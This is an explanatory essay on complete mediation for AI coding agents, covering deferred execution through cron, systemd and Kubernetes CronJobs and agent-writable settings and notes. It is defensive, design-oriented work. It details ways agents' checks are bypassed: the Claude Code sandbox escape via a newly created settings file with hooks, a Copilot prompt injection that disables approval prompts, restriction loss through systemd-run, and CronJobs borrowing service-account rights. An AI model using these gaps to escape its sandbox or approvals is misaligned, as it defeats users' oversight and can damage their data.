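# Complete mediation and AI agents that write code to be run later

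## What a reference monitor requires and where an agent's checks sit

A reference monitor is a mechanism in a computer system that decides whether to allow each attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. It must check every attempt, the programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be simple enough for people to verify that it works. Complete mediation is the first of these requirements, that every access covered by a policy is checked every time it happens. Both ideas come from the early 1970s, when many people shared one large computer and some of them might be hostile.

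The ideas have a new use in AI coding agents, programs in which a language model reads files, writes code and runs commands on somebody's machine, usually with a check on each action before it takes place. Such a check works well when an action takes effect immediately, but less well when the agent writes a script that the machine's scheduler will run at midnight. The script is only text in a file when the check happens, and a different program later runs it without going through the agent's check. Deferred execution means running code or configuration after the action that wrote it has passed its check, often by a different program.

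### Anderson's three requirements

The US Air Force wanted computers on which people with different security clearances could work at the same time. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of specialists that no commercial system could do this safely if its users were free to write programs. The panel worried mainly that someone with a legitimate account would write a program to subvert the operating system from inside, so the defence had to be in whatever controls the execution of arbitrary programs.

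Anderson's scheme starts from a table in which each row represents a subject (a user or program that can act) and each column an object, such as a file, a device or another program. Each cell lists the permitted kinds of use, such as read, write or execute. The reference monitor is the idea that the system checks every reference by any program against such a list. Anderson called the hardware and software that implement this idea the "reference validation mechanism", but "reference monitor" now commonly covers both.

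The mechanism must meet three requirements. It must be tamperproof, since a program that can alter it can make its decisions worthless. It must always be invoked. And it must be small enough that people can show their analysis and testing of it to be complete, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold. The second requirement has an important consequence for agents. Anderson reasoned that if checking stops for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and analysable.

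His worked example of failure was a Honeywell mainframe, the HIS 635, with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read from or write to a device, however, the program called on GCOS III, and most of GCOS III ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III did not qualify as the checking mechanism either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely and testers had repeatedly broken into it. The scheduler in the midnight example is in roughly the same position as GCOS III, since it acts on material supplied by a restricted party but is not subject to that party's restrictions.

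Anderson did think that a database query system could be secure even on such a machine if it checked every reference to the data and gave its users no way to write programs. This sets aside the risk that the system's builders had planted hidden flaws. A coding agent is close to the opposite case, since its job is to write programs.

The reference monitor concept assumes that the system knows who each user is, that the physical premises and communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works.

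### Complete mediation and remembered checks

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One was complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They considered this principle the main foundation of a protection system. They wrote that it applies during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and that it requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. It also gives designers reason to be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

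Suppose a system checks that a program may read a file, stores the answer, and uses it to allow later reads. If the owner then withdraws permission, the stored answer is wrong until something updates it. Saltzer and Schroeder had such changes of authority in mind, but their warning about remembered checks extends to deferred execution, where the authority stays the same and the use of the object changes. If somebody approves a file as text and a program later runs it as code, the approval to write the file has in effect become approval to run it.

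Complete mediation also requires identifying the source of every request. When a scheduled job that an agent wrote opens a file at midnight, the request comes from a process running under the user's account. Nothing in the request links it to the agent unless someone has arranged to record that link.

Saltzer and Schroeder also pointed out that whether a person can reach a file depends on his current permissions, whether he can change them, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. An agent that can edit the file holding its own permissions raises this problem.

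"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" treats a violation of its design principles as a symptom of possible trouble, not as the breaking of an absolute rule. The designer should review the violation until the trouble is either accounted for or shown to be unimportant. This standard is sensible for agents too. A hole in a monitor's coverage is a reason to look further, but it does not prove that harm will follow.

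### How a coding agent acts

A language model produces text, and the ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions the model proposes. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven such systems and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest system, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a harness of roughly 100 lines, and its loop shows the whole cycle. The harness sends the model a task description. The model replies with one or more commands, and the harness runs each as a separate process and appends the output to the conversation. The harness then queries the model again, repeating the cycle until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit.

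Larger products run a per-action check before executing a proposed action. The check allows the action, refuses it or asks the user about it. Users can often add their own checks with hooks, which are commands that a program runs automatically when a given event occurs. *YUL* (2026) explains that a hook in a coding agent can block a tool call (a request by the model to use one of the functions the harness offers) before it runs, and that the model then receives the hook's message instead of a result and can try a corrected call. Git, the version-control program, and many build tools also have hooks, so an agent may work under hooks in its own harness while being able to write hooks for somebody else's program.

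The operating system may also enforce a sandbox around the agent's checks, limiting what a process and its children can read, write or contact. The sandbox typically lets the agent write in its workspace (the project folder it is working on) and in few other places. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, distinguishes the layers by strength, calling an instruction in a project file a preference, a permission rule a control, and a sandbox an operating-system boundary.

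Products differ widely in which layers they have. OpenAI's Codex has four, according to Barbaste and colleagues: written rules about commands, hooks, a separate model session that reviews actions which would otherwise need the user's approval, and an operating-system sandbox. OpenCode relies on permission rules alone. Hermes has no isolation of its own and leaves containment to whichever execution environment the user plugs in. Pi's developers decline to build a partial sandbox inside the agent's own process because they think users could easily mistake it for a security boundary.

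Host programs, such as editors and schedulers, are outside these layers. They run on the user's machine but not in the agent's sandbox, and they often read the project folder that the agent writes to. Some agents also have a built-in feature for scheduling their own future work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* lists this among the things Claude Code does.

### Complete with respect to what?

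A monitor is complete only relative to a policy and a set of events. Let E be the set of events that the policy covers, and let M be the set of events that reach the monitor before they take effect. Mediation is complete for that policy when

E ⊆ M

or, in words, when every event that the policy covers is one the monitor gets to decide.

Suppose the policy is that no code written by the agent may send project files over the internet. If the agent runs code that uploads the files, and the monitor decides on the upload itself, then the monitor has checked an event the policy governs. If the agent instead writes an upload script for the scheduler to run at midnight, the monitor checks the write, which the policy doesn't govern because writing a file sends nothing over the internet. The monitor doesn't check the upload at midnight, which the policy does govern. Mediation is therefore incomplete,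 even though the monitor checked every action the agent took and didn't malfunction.

Mediation is complete under a narrower policy that forbids only upload requests by the agent itself, because E then contains fewer events and all of them reach the monitor. Readers therefore learn little from a claim of complete mediation unless they know the policy.

The operating system's own monitor does check whether the user's account may open the project files and use the network during the midnight run. For a policy about user accounts, that mediation may well be complete. But the monitor cannot apply a rule about the agent, because the request arrives under the user's account. Containment therefore requires each event to reach the monitor with the information the policy depends on, which is the old requirement to identify the source of each request.

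The monitor must also be able to stop the event. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) distinguishes actions that an enforcement mechanism can control from those it can only observe. A log entry stating that the scheduler ran a job at midnight is an observation, so it does not put the job in M, though it may help an investigator later.

The difference between E and M is sometimes measurable. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system for agents whose kernel checks the tool calls they make through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its author first reported 123 paths from agent to system, all mediated, but withdrew that figure after a recount found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated. The author now claims complete mediation only for tool calls and for the functions the system offers to sandboxed agent programs,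 while six paths through ordinary system calls still lack a check.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) found similar gaps in working products. It tested nine security mechanisms across six coding-agent harnesses, and some attack effects persisted because they occurred on an execution path that the mechanism did not cover.

Whether mediation is complete also depends on what counts as the agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) includes every process that runs on the agent's behalf: the model, the code that drives it and anything these start. It states that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act that bypasses the checks. This definition of the agent alone would miss the midnight job, because the scheduler was running before the agent arrived and so isn't a process the agent started. The job is covered by the paper's isolation condition, which rules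 out any effect on the protected system through files, shared memory or messages to other processes, including a file left for the scheduler to run. The usual way to meet the condition is a sandbox with no network route, except perhaps to the model's provider, and no access to the checker's files or credentials.

Ciliberto and colleagues add that isolation is sufficient for safety but not strictly necessary. An agent can keep some direct access if the designers have accounted for everything that anyone could do with it. Designers can also mediate a resource instead of an agent, so that everyone who wants the resource has to pass the same check. A check on every program's outgoing connections would stop the midnight upload without anyone needing to know who wrote the script.

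*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) argues that enforcement for coding agents belongs where the system resolves file names, starts processes and opens connections, because build hooks that persist between sessions, along with several other old techniques, operate below the level of the tool call. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor at the boundary of the machine in which the agent runs, because a monitor on tool calls covers only the actions that the agent declares.

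### Three conditions for the gap

Deferred execution opens a gap only when the agent can write something that a program later runs or uses as configuration, and that later run either is not checked by the agent's monitor or has rights that the agent lacks. Configuration matters because a settings file can determine which command another program starts, even if it contains no code.

Removing any one of the conditions closes the gap:

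- The agent cannot write the file. Codex keeps a project's Git directory read-only even inside a writable workspace, so the agent cannot leave a hook there.
- No program runs or obeys the file. An agent writes a plain-text summary into a folder from which no program loads code or settings.
- The later run stays under the same monitor with the same rights. An agent writes a test script and runs it inside its own sandbox, where the script can do only what the agent could do.

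The third example depends on which monitor one means. The sandbox still limits everything the script does, but a check in the harness covered only the command that started it. One half of the third condition can also hold without the other. A scheduled job may have no more file permissions than the agent and still bypass a monitor that would have prompted the user before any deletion.

Removing a condition can make an agent less useful. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, read-only mode, which takes away the agent's ability to write, reduced the success of attacks but also prevented a good deal of useful work. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a less restrictive approach in Ark, a research prototype that copies the project to a temporary folder and does all its reading, editing and testing there. The model cannot choose the test command, but it can change the code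 that the tests execute. The copy adds protection because a program that works on the original project cannot run a change while that change exists only in the copy.

The alternative is to leave the conditions in place and make it possible for a monitor to check the later event. One technique is staging, which applies changes to a temporary copy so that someone can inspect them before committing or discarding them. Another is a provenance label, which records where a file's content came from or which program wrote it, so that a later check can use that information. A third is an admission check, which applies a policy to decide whether a job or program may run when it is about to start, whoever asked for it.

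*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) concedes that some operations escape its hooks, and it treats anything without a label as untrusted. This default is cautious, but it helps only if the later use of an unlabeled file passes through one of the hooks.

### ARM's claim to meet all three requirements

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor on tool calls can meet the requirements of a reference monitor. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents one, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), and states that it achieves all three classical properties.

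ARM is a proxy between the model and the server that runs its tools. Every tool call goes to ARM first and passes through four layers of rules. The first sets fixed limits, such as forbidden file paths. The second examines where the data in the call came from, the third derives constraints from the tool's declared inputs, and the fourth applies the operator's own rules. Any layer can refuse the call. If none does, ARM forwards it and records the result in a graph of calls and data.

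ARM is designed to provide complete mediation by being the only path between the model and its tools. For tamper resistance, it runs as a separate process whose rules and records the agent cannot modify. For verifiability, its rules are deterministic and people can test each layer separately. The enforcement code is about 910 lines of Python, much smaller than GCOS III.

ARM is stronger than a check that considers each action alone, because it gives a call the lowest trust level found among all the data that fed into it, however many steps back. It also treats writing files and running code as privileged actions. If an agent reads a hostile web page and then tries to write a script based on it, ARM can refuse the write if the graph records the connection. For content with a known untrusted origin, this removes the first of the three conditions, so the midnight job is never created.

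Chinaei also proves that every path in the graph from a source below the trust threshold to an approved tool call passes at least one check. The proof starts from the fact that every tool call passes through the proxy, in a model where the agent affects the outside world only through tool calls. In the terms used above, E and M are both the set of tool calls, and containment follows from the way the system is built.

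The claim is correct for that policy. Extending it to everything that happens on the machine requires assuming that a tool's relevant effects either occur within the approved call or return to ARM as another call. This assumption may not hold for a tool that writes files. ARM checks the write, but if a scheduler later runs the file, there is no tool call, so the graph gets no new entry and the theorem does not apply. When a tool runs code, a single approval covers everything the code does.

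The check on origins also misses some risky writes. Under ARM's definitions, a call that isn't linked to any recorded data receives the highest trust level. A harmful script that the model wrote by mistake, without using any tool's output, would therefore pass this check, though another layer might still stop it.

Chinaei acknowledges part of this, writing that complete mediation depends on routing every call through the proxy and that code alone cannot guarantee this. ARM blocked all three attacks in the evaluation, and a simpler baseline missed all three. These results do not settle the rest, because each attack ended with the agent trying to send an email, an action that finishes when the call does.

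Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that enforcing policy only at the tool call can leave mediation incomplete. They note that conventional systems have several layers where a designer can place a check, while agents go straight from a natural-language request to a tool call. They regard choosing a better level as an open research problem.

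The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different policies in mind. If an operator's rules cover only which tools the model may call and with what data, a correctly installed proxy can provide complete mediation. Most people who install a coding agent probably care more about what happens to their files and credentials, whichever program is responsible. For them, a proxy is enough only if every tool behind it has finished acting by the time the call returns.

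## Scheduled jobs on Unix and Kubernetes

Scheduled jobs are the clearest form of deferred execution, because they exist to run programs later. Unix systems have had them for about half a century through cron, a background program that starts other programs at set times. Kubernetes, a system that runs software in containers across many machines, has its own version. The two differ in what they check when a job starts.

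### A cleaning job at 02:00

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to stop old backups from filling the disk. At 14:00 the agent writes a script in the workspace. The script deletes everything more than thirty days old from a folder called "archive". At 14:01 the agent schedules it to run every night at 02:00, and at 14:02 the session ends. There is no attacker, and a trial run at 14:00 would have worked.

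But the script gives the folder's name without its full location, so which folder it acts on depends on where the script starts. The agent was working in the project folder, but cron starts a user's jobs in the user's home folder, which contains another "archive" folder with ten years of tax records. At 02:00 the script deletes most of them.

| Time | Event | Agent's own monitor | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
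| 14:00 | The agent writes the script | The harness decides on the write | The kernel checks that the account may write in the workspace |
| 14:01 | The agent schedules the script | The harness decides on the scheduling command | The scheduling program checks whether the account may schedule jobs |
| 14:02 | The session ends | None | None that affects the job |
| 02:00 | Cron starts the script, which deletes files | None, since the harness is no longer running | Cron applies any rules about the account, and the kernel checks every file operation against the owner's rights |

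At 02:00, the kernel, the core of the operating system, correctly allows each deletion because users may delete their own tax records. If the user's policy required the agent to ask before deleting anything outside the workspace, mediation is incomplete for that policy.

The example assumes that the scheduling command runs outside any sandbox. A sandbox that confines writes to the workspace would normally block the command, because schedules are stored elsewhere on the disk. But a user who wants nightly cleaning may well approve an exception.

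A careful reviewer could have spotted the incomplete folder name at 14:00, but no check at that time could have listed all the files the script would delete over the following months, because many of them did not exist yet.

### Where schedulers keep a job and whose rights it gets

Cron reads its jobs from tables called crontabs, in which each job has a line with a time and a command. A program also called crontab installs a user's table (Vixie and Dean, 2019, *crontab(1)*). The tables are in a system folder, and users are not supposed to edit them directly. Each table is named after an account, and its jobs run with that account's rights.

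Administrators can also add jobs to system-wide tables. Each entry in these tables names a user, and the job runs as that user, according to Red Hat's guide to automating tasks. Anyone who can write to a system-wide table can therefore schedule a command to run as root, the account with nearly unlimited rights.

Cron loads the tables into memory, checks every job once a minute, and picks up changed tables without a restart, according to *cron(8)* (Vixie, Mašláňová, Dean and colleagues, 2013). Once a job is loaded, nothing connects it to the agent, because an ordinary entry has no field for the program that created it. Cron mails a job's output to the table's owner, so if the script printed a list of the files it deleted, the user might find it in the morning.

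Many Linux systems also offer timers through systemd, the program that starts and supervises their services. A systemd job normally has a timer file, which sets when it runs, and a separate service file, which sets what it runs. By default the timer starts the service with the same name, but a setting can point it to a different one (*systemd.timer(5)*). A reviewer who reads only the timer file learns when the job will run and the name of the service, but not what the service does. A system-wide service runs as root unless its file names another account, while a service in a user's own instance of systemd runs as that user.

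The job may not run at 02:00 either. If the computer is asleep then, a calendar timer runs the job when the computer wakes. If the computer is off, the timer misses the run, unless its file enables an option to catch up when the timer next becomes active. A user's own timers also depend on that user's instance of systemd, which, according to ArchWiki, stops when the user's last login session closes unless someone has enabled automatic start-up. Oracle describes the same default for Oracle Linux. A harness that stayed open until 02:00 to monitor the job could therefore still miss it.

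Two files, cron.allow and cron.deny, control which users may run crontab. If cron.allow exists, only the users it lists may run crontab. If only cron.deny exists, every user may run it except those listed. If neither exists, the version that Vixie and Dean document allows only root, while on Debian access depends on how the site has configured cron, according to *crontab.1*. SUSE's *Restricting cron* explains that SUSE Linux has no cron.allow by default, so every user can create jobs unless cron.deny lists them.

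These lists cannot separate a user from the user's agent when both work under the same account. They also control only who can install jobs. Vixie and Dean warn that barring a user from crontab does not affect the user's existing table, whose jobs keep running until somebody removes it. The table in effect stores the result of an earlier permission check, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted.

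Cron can apply further rules through PAM, the Linux modules for logins and account restrictions. These rules concern accounts, so they too apply equally to the user and the agent. SELinux, a Linux security module, can add a check on the cron table itself.

### Why the sandbox does not follow the job

A Unix process inherits the restrictions of the process that started it, so a sandbox covers whatever the agent runs directly. If the agent instead writes a line in a crontab, cron starts the job later. Cron runs outside any agent's sandbox, so the job doesn't inherit the sandbox's restrictions.

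Arch Linux's copy of the systemd manual describes this limit for one restriction, NoNewPrivileges, which stops a service and all its descendants from gaining extra rights by launching a program that carries special privileges. It does not affect processes that other programs start at the service's request. The manual's examples are crontab, "at" (which runs a job once at a later time), systemd-run (which has systemd start a program) and any service that accepts messages from other processes.

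Restrictions can be lost even without a delay. A program can use systemd-run to have systemd start another program immediately, and the new process still isn't a descendant of the program that requested it. The restrictions are lost because a separate service starts the process, and a twelve-hour wait only makes the loss harder to notice. A designer can prevent this by blocking the agent's access to such services or by changing them to apply the requester's limits to whatever they start.

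### Approving a path, approving content and approving a plan

The cron table in the example contains the script's path but not its text. Suppose that the next afternoon the user asks an agent to tidy up the project's scripts, and the agent changes thirty days to three. The harness allows the edit because it is an ordinary write in the workspace. The cron table stays the same, so nothing prompts a new decision about scheduling, and cron runs the new version at 02:00. The user approved running the old version nightly and later approved writing the new one, but nobody approved running the new one nightly.

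Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Let c(p, t) be the content at path p at time t. An approval at time t₀ rests on c(p, t₀), while a run at time t₁ uses c(p, t₁). The approval covers what runs only if

c(p, t₀) = c(p, t₁)

and a check on the path alone cannot establish this. The interval may be months, as with a nightly job, or milliseconds, if the file changes after the harness has read it and before the shell opens it. The same condition applies to everything else the script loads, such as settings files and libraries.

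Cron's tables can have a similar mismatch. A table may be a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. If cron relies on the kernel for change notifications, it does not automatically detect changes to a linked table, so an administrator has to signal it to reload. Until then, somebody who inspects the table at 01:59 could be reading a different job from the one in cron's memory.

One repair is to tie approval to the script's content. When the reviewer approves the script, the system records its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other text will share. At 02:00 a launcher copies the file to a place the agent cannot write to and runs the copy only if its hash matches the approved one. If the launcher instead checked the original and then reopened it by path, the content could change in between. The agent must also be unable to modify the launcher, the list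 of approved hashes or the cron entry that calls the launcher, as Anderson's tamperproof requirement implies.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes Rel(AI)Build, which uses hashes in this way when it installs files. Rel(AI)Build is a layer of ordinary code that sits above existing harnesses and manages agent definitions, the files that set an agent's instructions, tools and permissions. The installer recomputes the hash of each definition it fetches and aborts if the result differs from the approved definition's hash. In a test with ten altered files, the installer rejected all ten. Madatha acknowledges that this confirms little more than that a hash check detects a changed hash.

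Two limits of the design matter for scheduled jobs. Rel(AI)Build checks files at installation, so a file that changes afterwards would need another check when a program uses it. It also keeps a stamped record of what it has installed, but by default any process under the same account can read the key and forge the stamp. An agent and its user usually share an account, so the record will catch accidents and careless edits, but not an agent that sets out to alter it.

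Checking the script's hash would not have protected the tax records, because the script was identical at 14:00 and 02:00 and only its starting folder was different. To account for that difference, the reviewer has to approve the script's actions, with every name already resolved to a specific object.

Terraform, a tool for creating and changing cloud servers, databases and networks, can work this way. The user writes configuration files that describe the infrastructure they want. Terraform compares the description with what exists and produces a plan listing what it would create, change or delete. The user can save the plan to a file, have a colleague review it, and then tell Terraform to apply that file. If the user applies changes without the saved file, Terraform calculates a new plan, which may differ from the one the colleague read.

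Terraform rejects a saved plan if its own record of the infrastructure has changed since it made the plan. This check misses manual changes in the cloud provider's console, because they do not alter that record. A plan may also include a step that runs a local script by its path, in which case the reviewer has again approved the path and not the script's contents.

For the cleaning job, a saved plan would be a list of files with their full paths. If the agent made the list in the project folder, it would contain only old backups, and the run at 02:00 would delete only those. If the agent made it under cron's conditions, the list would include the tax records, and the reviewer would probably notice them and prevent their deletion.

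The job runs every night, and different backups pass the thirty-day mark each time, so yesterday's plan is useless today. Few people will approve a list of files every night for years. The practical substitute is a rule, such as permission to delete only within one named folder, and something has to apply that rule each time the job runs.

### How Kubernetes checks a scheduled job

Kubernetes applies some of its rules at that point. Its basic unit of running software is the pod, one or more containers that run together on one machine. Namespaces divide a cluster of machines to keep the work of different teams or projects apart. Users rarely create pods themselves. They describe what they want in an object, and a program called a controller watches such objects and creates the pods.

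Kubernetes uses a CronJob object for nightly work. According to the *CronJob* documentation, it contains a schedule and a template. At roughly each scheduled time, a controller uses the template to create a Job, which manages its pods. Editing the CronJob affects only Jobs that start afterwards.

Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* documentation describes a built-in admission check, called Pod Security, that administrators can use to restrict pods. Each namespace can have one of three levels: privileged (no restrictions), baseline or restricted. Each level can apply in up to three modes. Enforce mode rejects a pod that breaks the rules, audit mode records the violation in a log, and warn mode shows the user a warning. Audit and warn modes also apply to pod templates, but enforce mode applies only to pods.

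Suppose that at 14:01 an agent creates a CronJob in a namespace that enforces the baseline level, and the CronJob's template specifies a privileged container, which would have nearly full control of its host machine. Kubernetes accepts the CronJob, with a warning if warn mode is on. At 02:00 the controller tries to create the pod, and Kubernetes rejects it. The agent's session ended long ago, but the check still applies because Kubernetes runs it when the pod is created, regardless of who wrote the template.

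Kubernetes' *KEP-2579* (2021), the design proposal for Pod Security, explains the reasons for this arrangement. An earlier mechanism tied each policy either to the user who requested a pod or to the identity under which the pod would run. Tying it to the user seemed natural but broke controllers, because the controller requests the pod. The new design ties the policy to the namespace instead. Other admission components may alter a pod on its way in, so a template does not always match the finished pod. This is another instance of the check-and-use problem, so the developers enforced the policy on pods and not on templates.

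They kept audit mode for templates, partly because it ties a violation to the user who made the request. By 02:00 the requester is a controller, so the earlier record keeps some of the information about the job's origin that cron discards. But if the agent uses its owner's credentials, the record will name the owner.

Exempting a user from Pod Security exempts only the pods that user creates directly. Kubernetes advises against exempting a controller, because doing so in effect exempts everyone who can create the objects the controller acts on. Anderson's argument about programs that escape checking applies to an exempted controller.

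Kubernetes also handles policy changes better than cron.deny does. If an administrator tightens a namespace from baseline to restricted at 18:00, the pod at 02:00 must meet the new level, even though the CronJob is older than the change. However, the administrator may not know in advance that a job will fail. When the enforced level changes, Kubernetes checks existing pods and warns about violations, but it does not check templates. If a nightly CronJob has no pod at 18:00 and its template violates the new level, Kubernetes gives no warning about it, and the next pod fails to start.

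Pod Security covers only how well a pod is isolated from the machine and from other pods. A cleaning job with ordinary access to a storage volume would pass even at the restricted level and could still delete the wrong folder. The proposal also excludes the choice of container image, which is the package of software that a container runs. A template that names an image by a tag, such as a version number, has the same weakness as a cron entry with a path, because the image's publisher can attach the tag to new content. Kubernetes also lets users name an image by its hash, which fixes the content.

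The check can also be avoided. A namespace without a label gets the privileged level by default, which forbids nothing. Pod Security does not examine commands run inside an existing pod. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* adds that anyone who can change a namespace's labels may be able to loosen its policy. It also says that one form of access to a cluster's machines lets someone run commands in every pod on them, bypassing admission control and audit logging.

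The other major difference from cron is which rights the later run has. A job in a user's own cron table runs with only that user's rights, while a pod runs under a service account, an identity for software rather than people. If the template names no service account, the pod gets the namespace's default one, as Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* guide explains. Kubernetes then gives the pod credentials for that account, normally a short-lived token that it renews automatically, according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* documentation.

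A template can name any service account in the namespace, so permission to create workloads (pods, or objects such as CronJobs that produce them) implicitly grants the rights of every service account there, as the Kubernetes documentation warns. It also gives access to the passwords, settings and storage volumes that pods in the namespace can mount. An agent that is allowed to create CronJobs but not to read stored passwords can therefore schedule a pod that reads them. It is safest to assume that an agent with permission to create workloads has access to everything in the namespace, and the usual precaution is to give the agent its own namespace.

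### Refusing writes to scheduling locations

A simpler remedy is to stop the agent from scheduling anything. Rel(AI)Build has a list of text patterns for commands and file locations that Madatha associates with documented attacks on the software supply chain. One group covers writes to cron, systemd and the standard folder of programs that a Linux desktop starts at login. The patterns apply to every agent, including the most privileged. Hooks in Claude Code check file writes and shell commands against the patterns before they go ahead, and a hook in Cursor, another coding tool, does the same for shell commands.

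Such a list is useful because it is predictable and takes little compute, and persuasive text in a web page cannot change what it matches. It would stop an agent that tried to write a job directly into cron's folders at 14:01, while the user was still there to ask what the agent was doing. It would also block the nightly cleaning that the user had requested, so asking the user for approval may work better here than refusing outright. Tether, a monitor that runs commands on a copy before deciding whether to allow them, refuses background jobs.

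There is little evidence about how much a list catches in use. Madatha tested the patterns with twenty command strings and file paths written to match them, and all twenty set off the controls. Madatha says that such results give no information about how well the patterns work in the field, and acknowledges that the list covers only what has appeared in publicly documented incidents.

After an agent has worked on the project, Rel(AI)Build's second check scans the added lines and blocks the next stage of work until the scan is clean. This applies the patterns again, but only to changes that Git records in the project. The scan would miss a new entry in cron's own folder, which is outside the project.

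More patterns would help only up to a point. The normal way to add a cron job is to run the crontab program, which writes the table itself, so a list of folders must also include the programs that write to them. With systemd-run, the agent can schedule a job without writing a schedule file. macOS, Windows, Kubernetes and the agents themselves also have scheduling features, database servers run stored tasks, and build services run nightly jobs. Installing a new program may add another scheduler.

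The deeper problem is that the relevant locations depend on what is already scheduled. Let R₀ be the set of files that the machine's schedulers read directly. Those files name scripts, the scripts load other files, and so on:

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {files that the contents of Rₙ cause a program to run or load}

The agent can affect a later run by changing any file in these sets. A fixed list covers only part of R₀. Building a complete list would require starting from the jobs on the particular machine, following every reference, and repeating the process whenever one of the files changed. Even then, the list could miss a file whose path a script computes at run time.

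A sandbox that allows writes only in the workspace avoids most of this, because nobody has to list the forbidden places. It still fails when one of the sets includes a file in the workspace. The cleaning script becomes such a file once the schedule exists, so both the sandbox and the list would allow the edit that changed thirty days to three.

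## Settings, notes and session records that an agent can rewrite

The cleaning script was an ordinary workspace file that cron would run later. Other files can later affect the agent itself, because its harness reads them when the next session starts. Settings determine what the monitor allows, and notes contain instructions for the model, so an agent that can write to these files can change what happens in later sessions.

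If a monitor reloads its rules each time it starts, Anderson's tamperproof requirement has to cover the rules as well as the code. Let Sₙ be the settings in force during session n, so that the monitor's decision about an action a is

d(a, Sₙ)

If the agent can write Sₙ₊₁ during session n, it can influence every decision in session n+1, even if the monitor's code never changes and all its decisions in session n are correct.

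### A settings file that did not exist yet

Claude Code can run the model's shell commands in a sandbox, which on Linux relies on bubblewrap. Hooks run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, according to Anthropic's documentation. This is reasonable as long as only the user writes hooks, but anyone who can write to the settings file that defines them can run commands outside the sandbox.

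MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), the public record of CVE-2026-25725, describes how sandboxed code could escape in Claude Code versions before 2.1.2. A project can have two settings files in the same folder. The sandbox made one of them read-only, but it protected the other only if that file existed when Claude Code started. If the file was missing, malicious code in the sandbox could create it, because the folder was writable, and add hooks that would run with the host's privileges when the user restarted Claude Code.

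All three conditions for the gap held. The agent's commands could write the file, Claude Code later applied its contents, and the hooks had permissions that the commands lacked. MITRE's record rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10 for severity. It also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no known exploitation when the record appeared in February 2026.

The mistake is easy to make with bubblewrap, which builds a process's view of the disk by attaching files and folders one at a time, each either writable or read-only. To protect one file in a writable folder, the sandbox attaches a read-only copy of the file's entry on top. If there is no file, there is nothing to attach. Let P be the set of paths that the policy should protect and X₀ the set of paths that exist at startup. Protection tied to existing files covers only

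P ∩ X₀

and the sandboxed process can create any other file in P. A tester who created a settings file and then tried to overwrite it from inside the sandbox would have seen the protection work.

A rule tied to the path covers all of P because it refuses any operation that would make a file appear at that path, whether by creating the file, moving another file into its place, or replacing the folder above it with a link to a different folder. Bubblewrap can enforce such a rule by attaching an empty read-only placeholder where the missing file would be, but the placeholder can confuse programs that expect to find nothing there. Making the whole folder read-only is simpler, but then the agent cannot edit anything else in it, even if the user asks.

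Version 2.1.2 fixed the flaw, but users can open similar gaps through their own settings. Claude Code lets them list commands to run outside the sandbox, for tools that do not work inside it. Anthropic warns that if an entry covers a script in the working folder, Claude can write that script and then run it with the user's full access. Users can also turn off the sandbox's limits on files while keeping its limits on the network. A sandboxed command can then rewrite the user's settings so that the next run has wider access.

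### Copilot's approval setting

In GitHub Copilot, Microsoft and GitHub's coding assistant, the change could take effect without a restart. When the agent edited a file in the VS Code editor, the user could review the edit and keep or undo it. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the agent had already saved the file to disk by then, so choosing "keep" did nothing. VS Code also reloaded some settings as soon as they changed. A GitHub researcher showed that hostile text in a public bug report could lead the agent to change a setting that controlled how a tool server started, and VS Code acted on the change before he could review it.

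Outside researchers reported the same underlying problem. One of them, Johann Rehberger of the security blog Embrace The Red, found that the agent could change the project's settings so that its later tool calls didn't need the user's approval. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* identifies this flaw as CVE-2025-53773. MITRE's record lists it as a command injection flaw that could let an unauthorised attacker run code on the user's machine, and rates its severity 7.8 out of 10.

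In the Claude Code case, the agent could add a command that ran outside its sandbox, while in the Copilot case it could switch off its own approval prompts. The change also took effect much sooner in Copilot, which suggests that protecting settings only between sessions is not enough. Claude Code also applies some changes to its lists of permitted folders during a session, so the next sandboxed command runs under the new rules.

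GitHub described two fixes. The first stopped VS Code's agent from editing files outside the workspace, which protects the user's general settings but not the project's, since those are inside the workspace. The second, which was still in the preview version when GitHub wrote, requires the user to confirm edits to sensitive files such as configuration files. That protects the project's settings too, if the user has to confirm before the agent saves the file.

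Project files that editors and Git act on can cause similar trouble in other programs.

### Notes that later sessions read

Agents often keep notes between sessions. Some are instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, in which users describe how they want the agent to work. Others are memory files, in which the agent records what it has learned, such as how to run the project's tests. The harness adds these notes to the model's input in later sessions.

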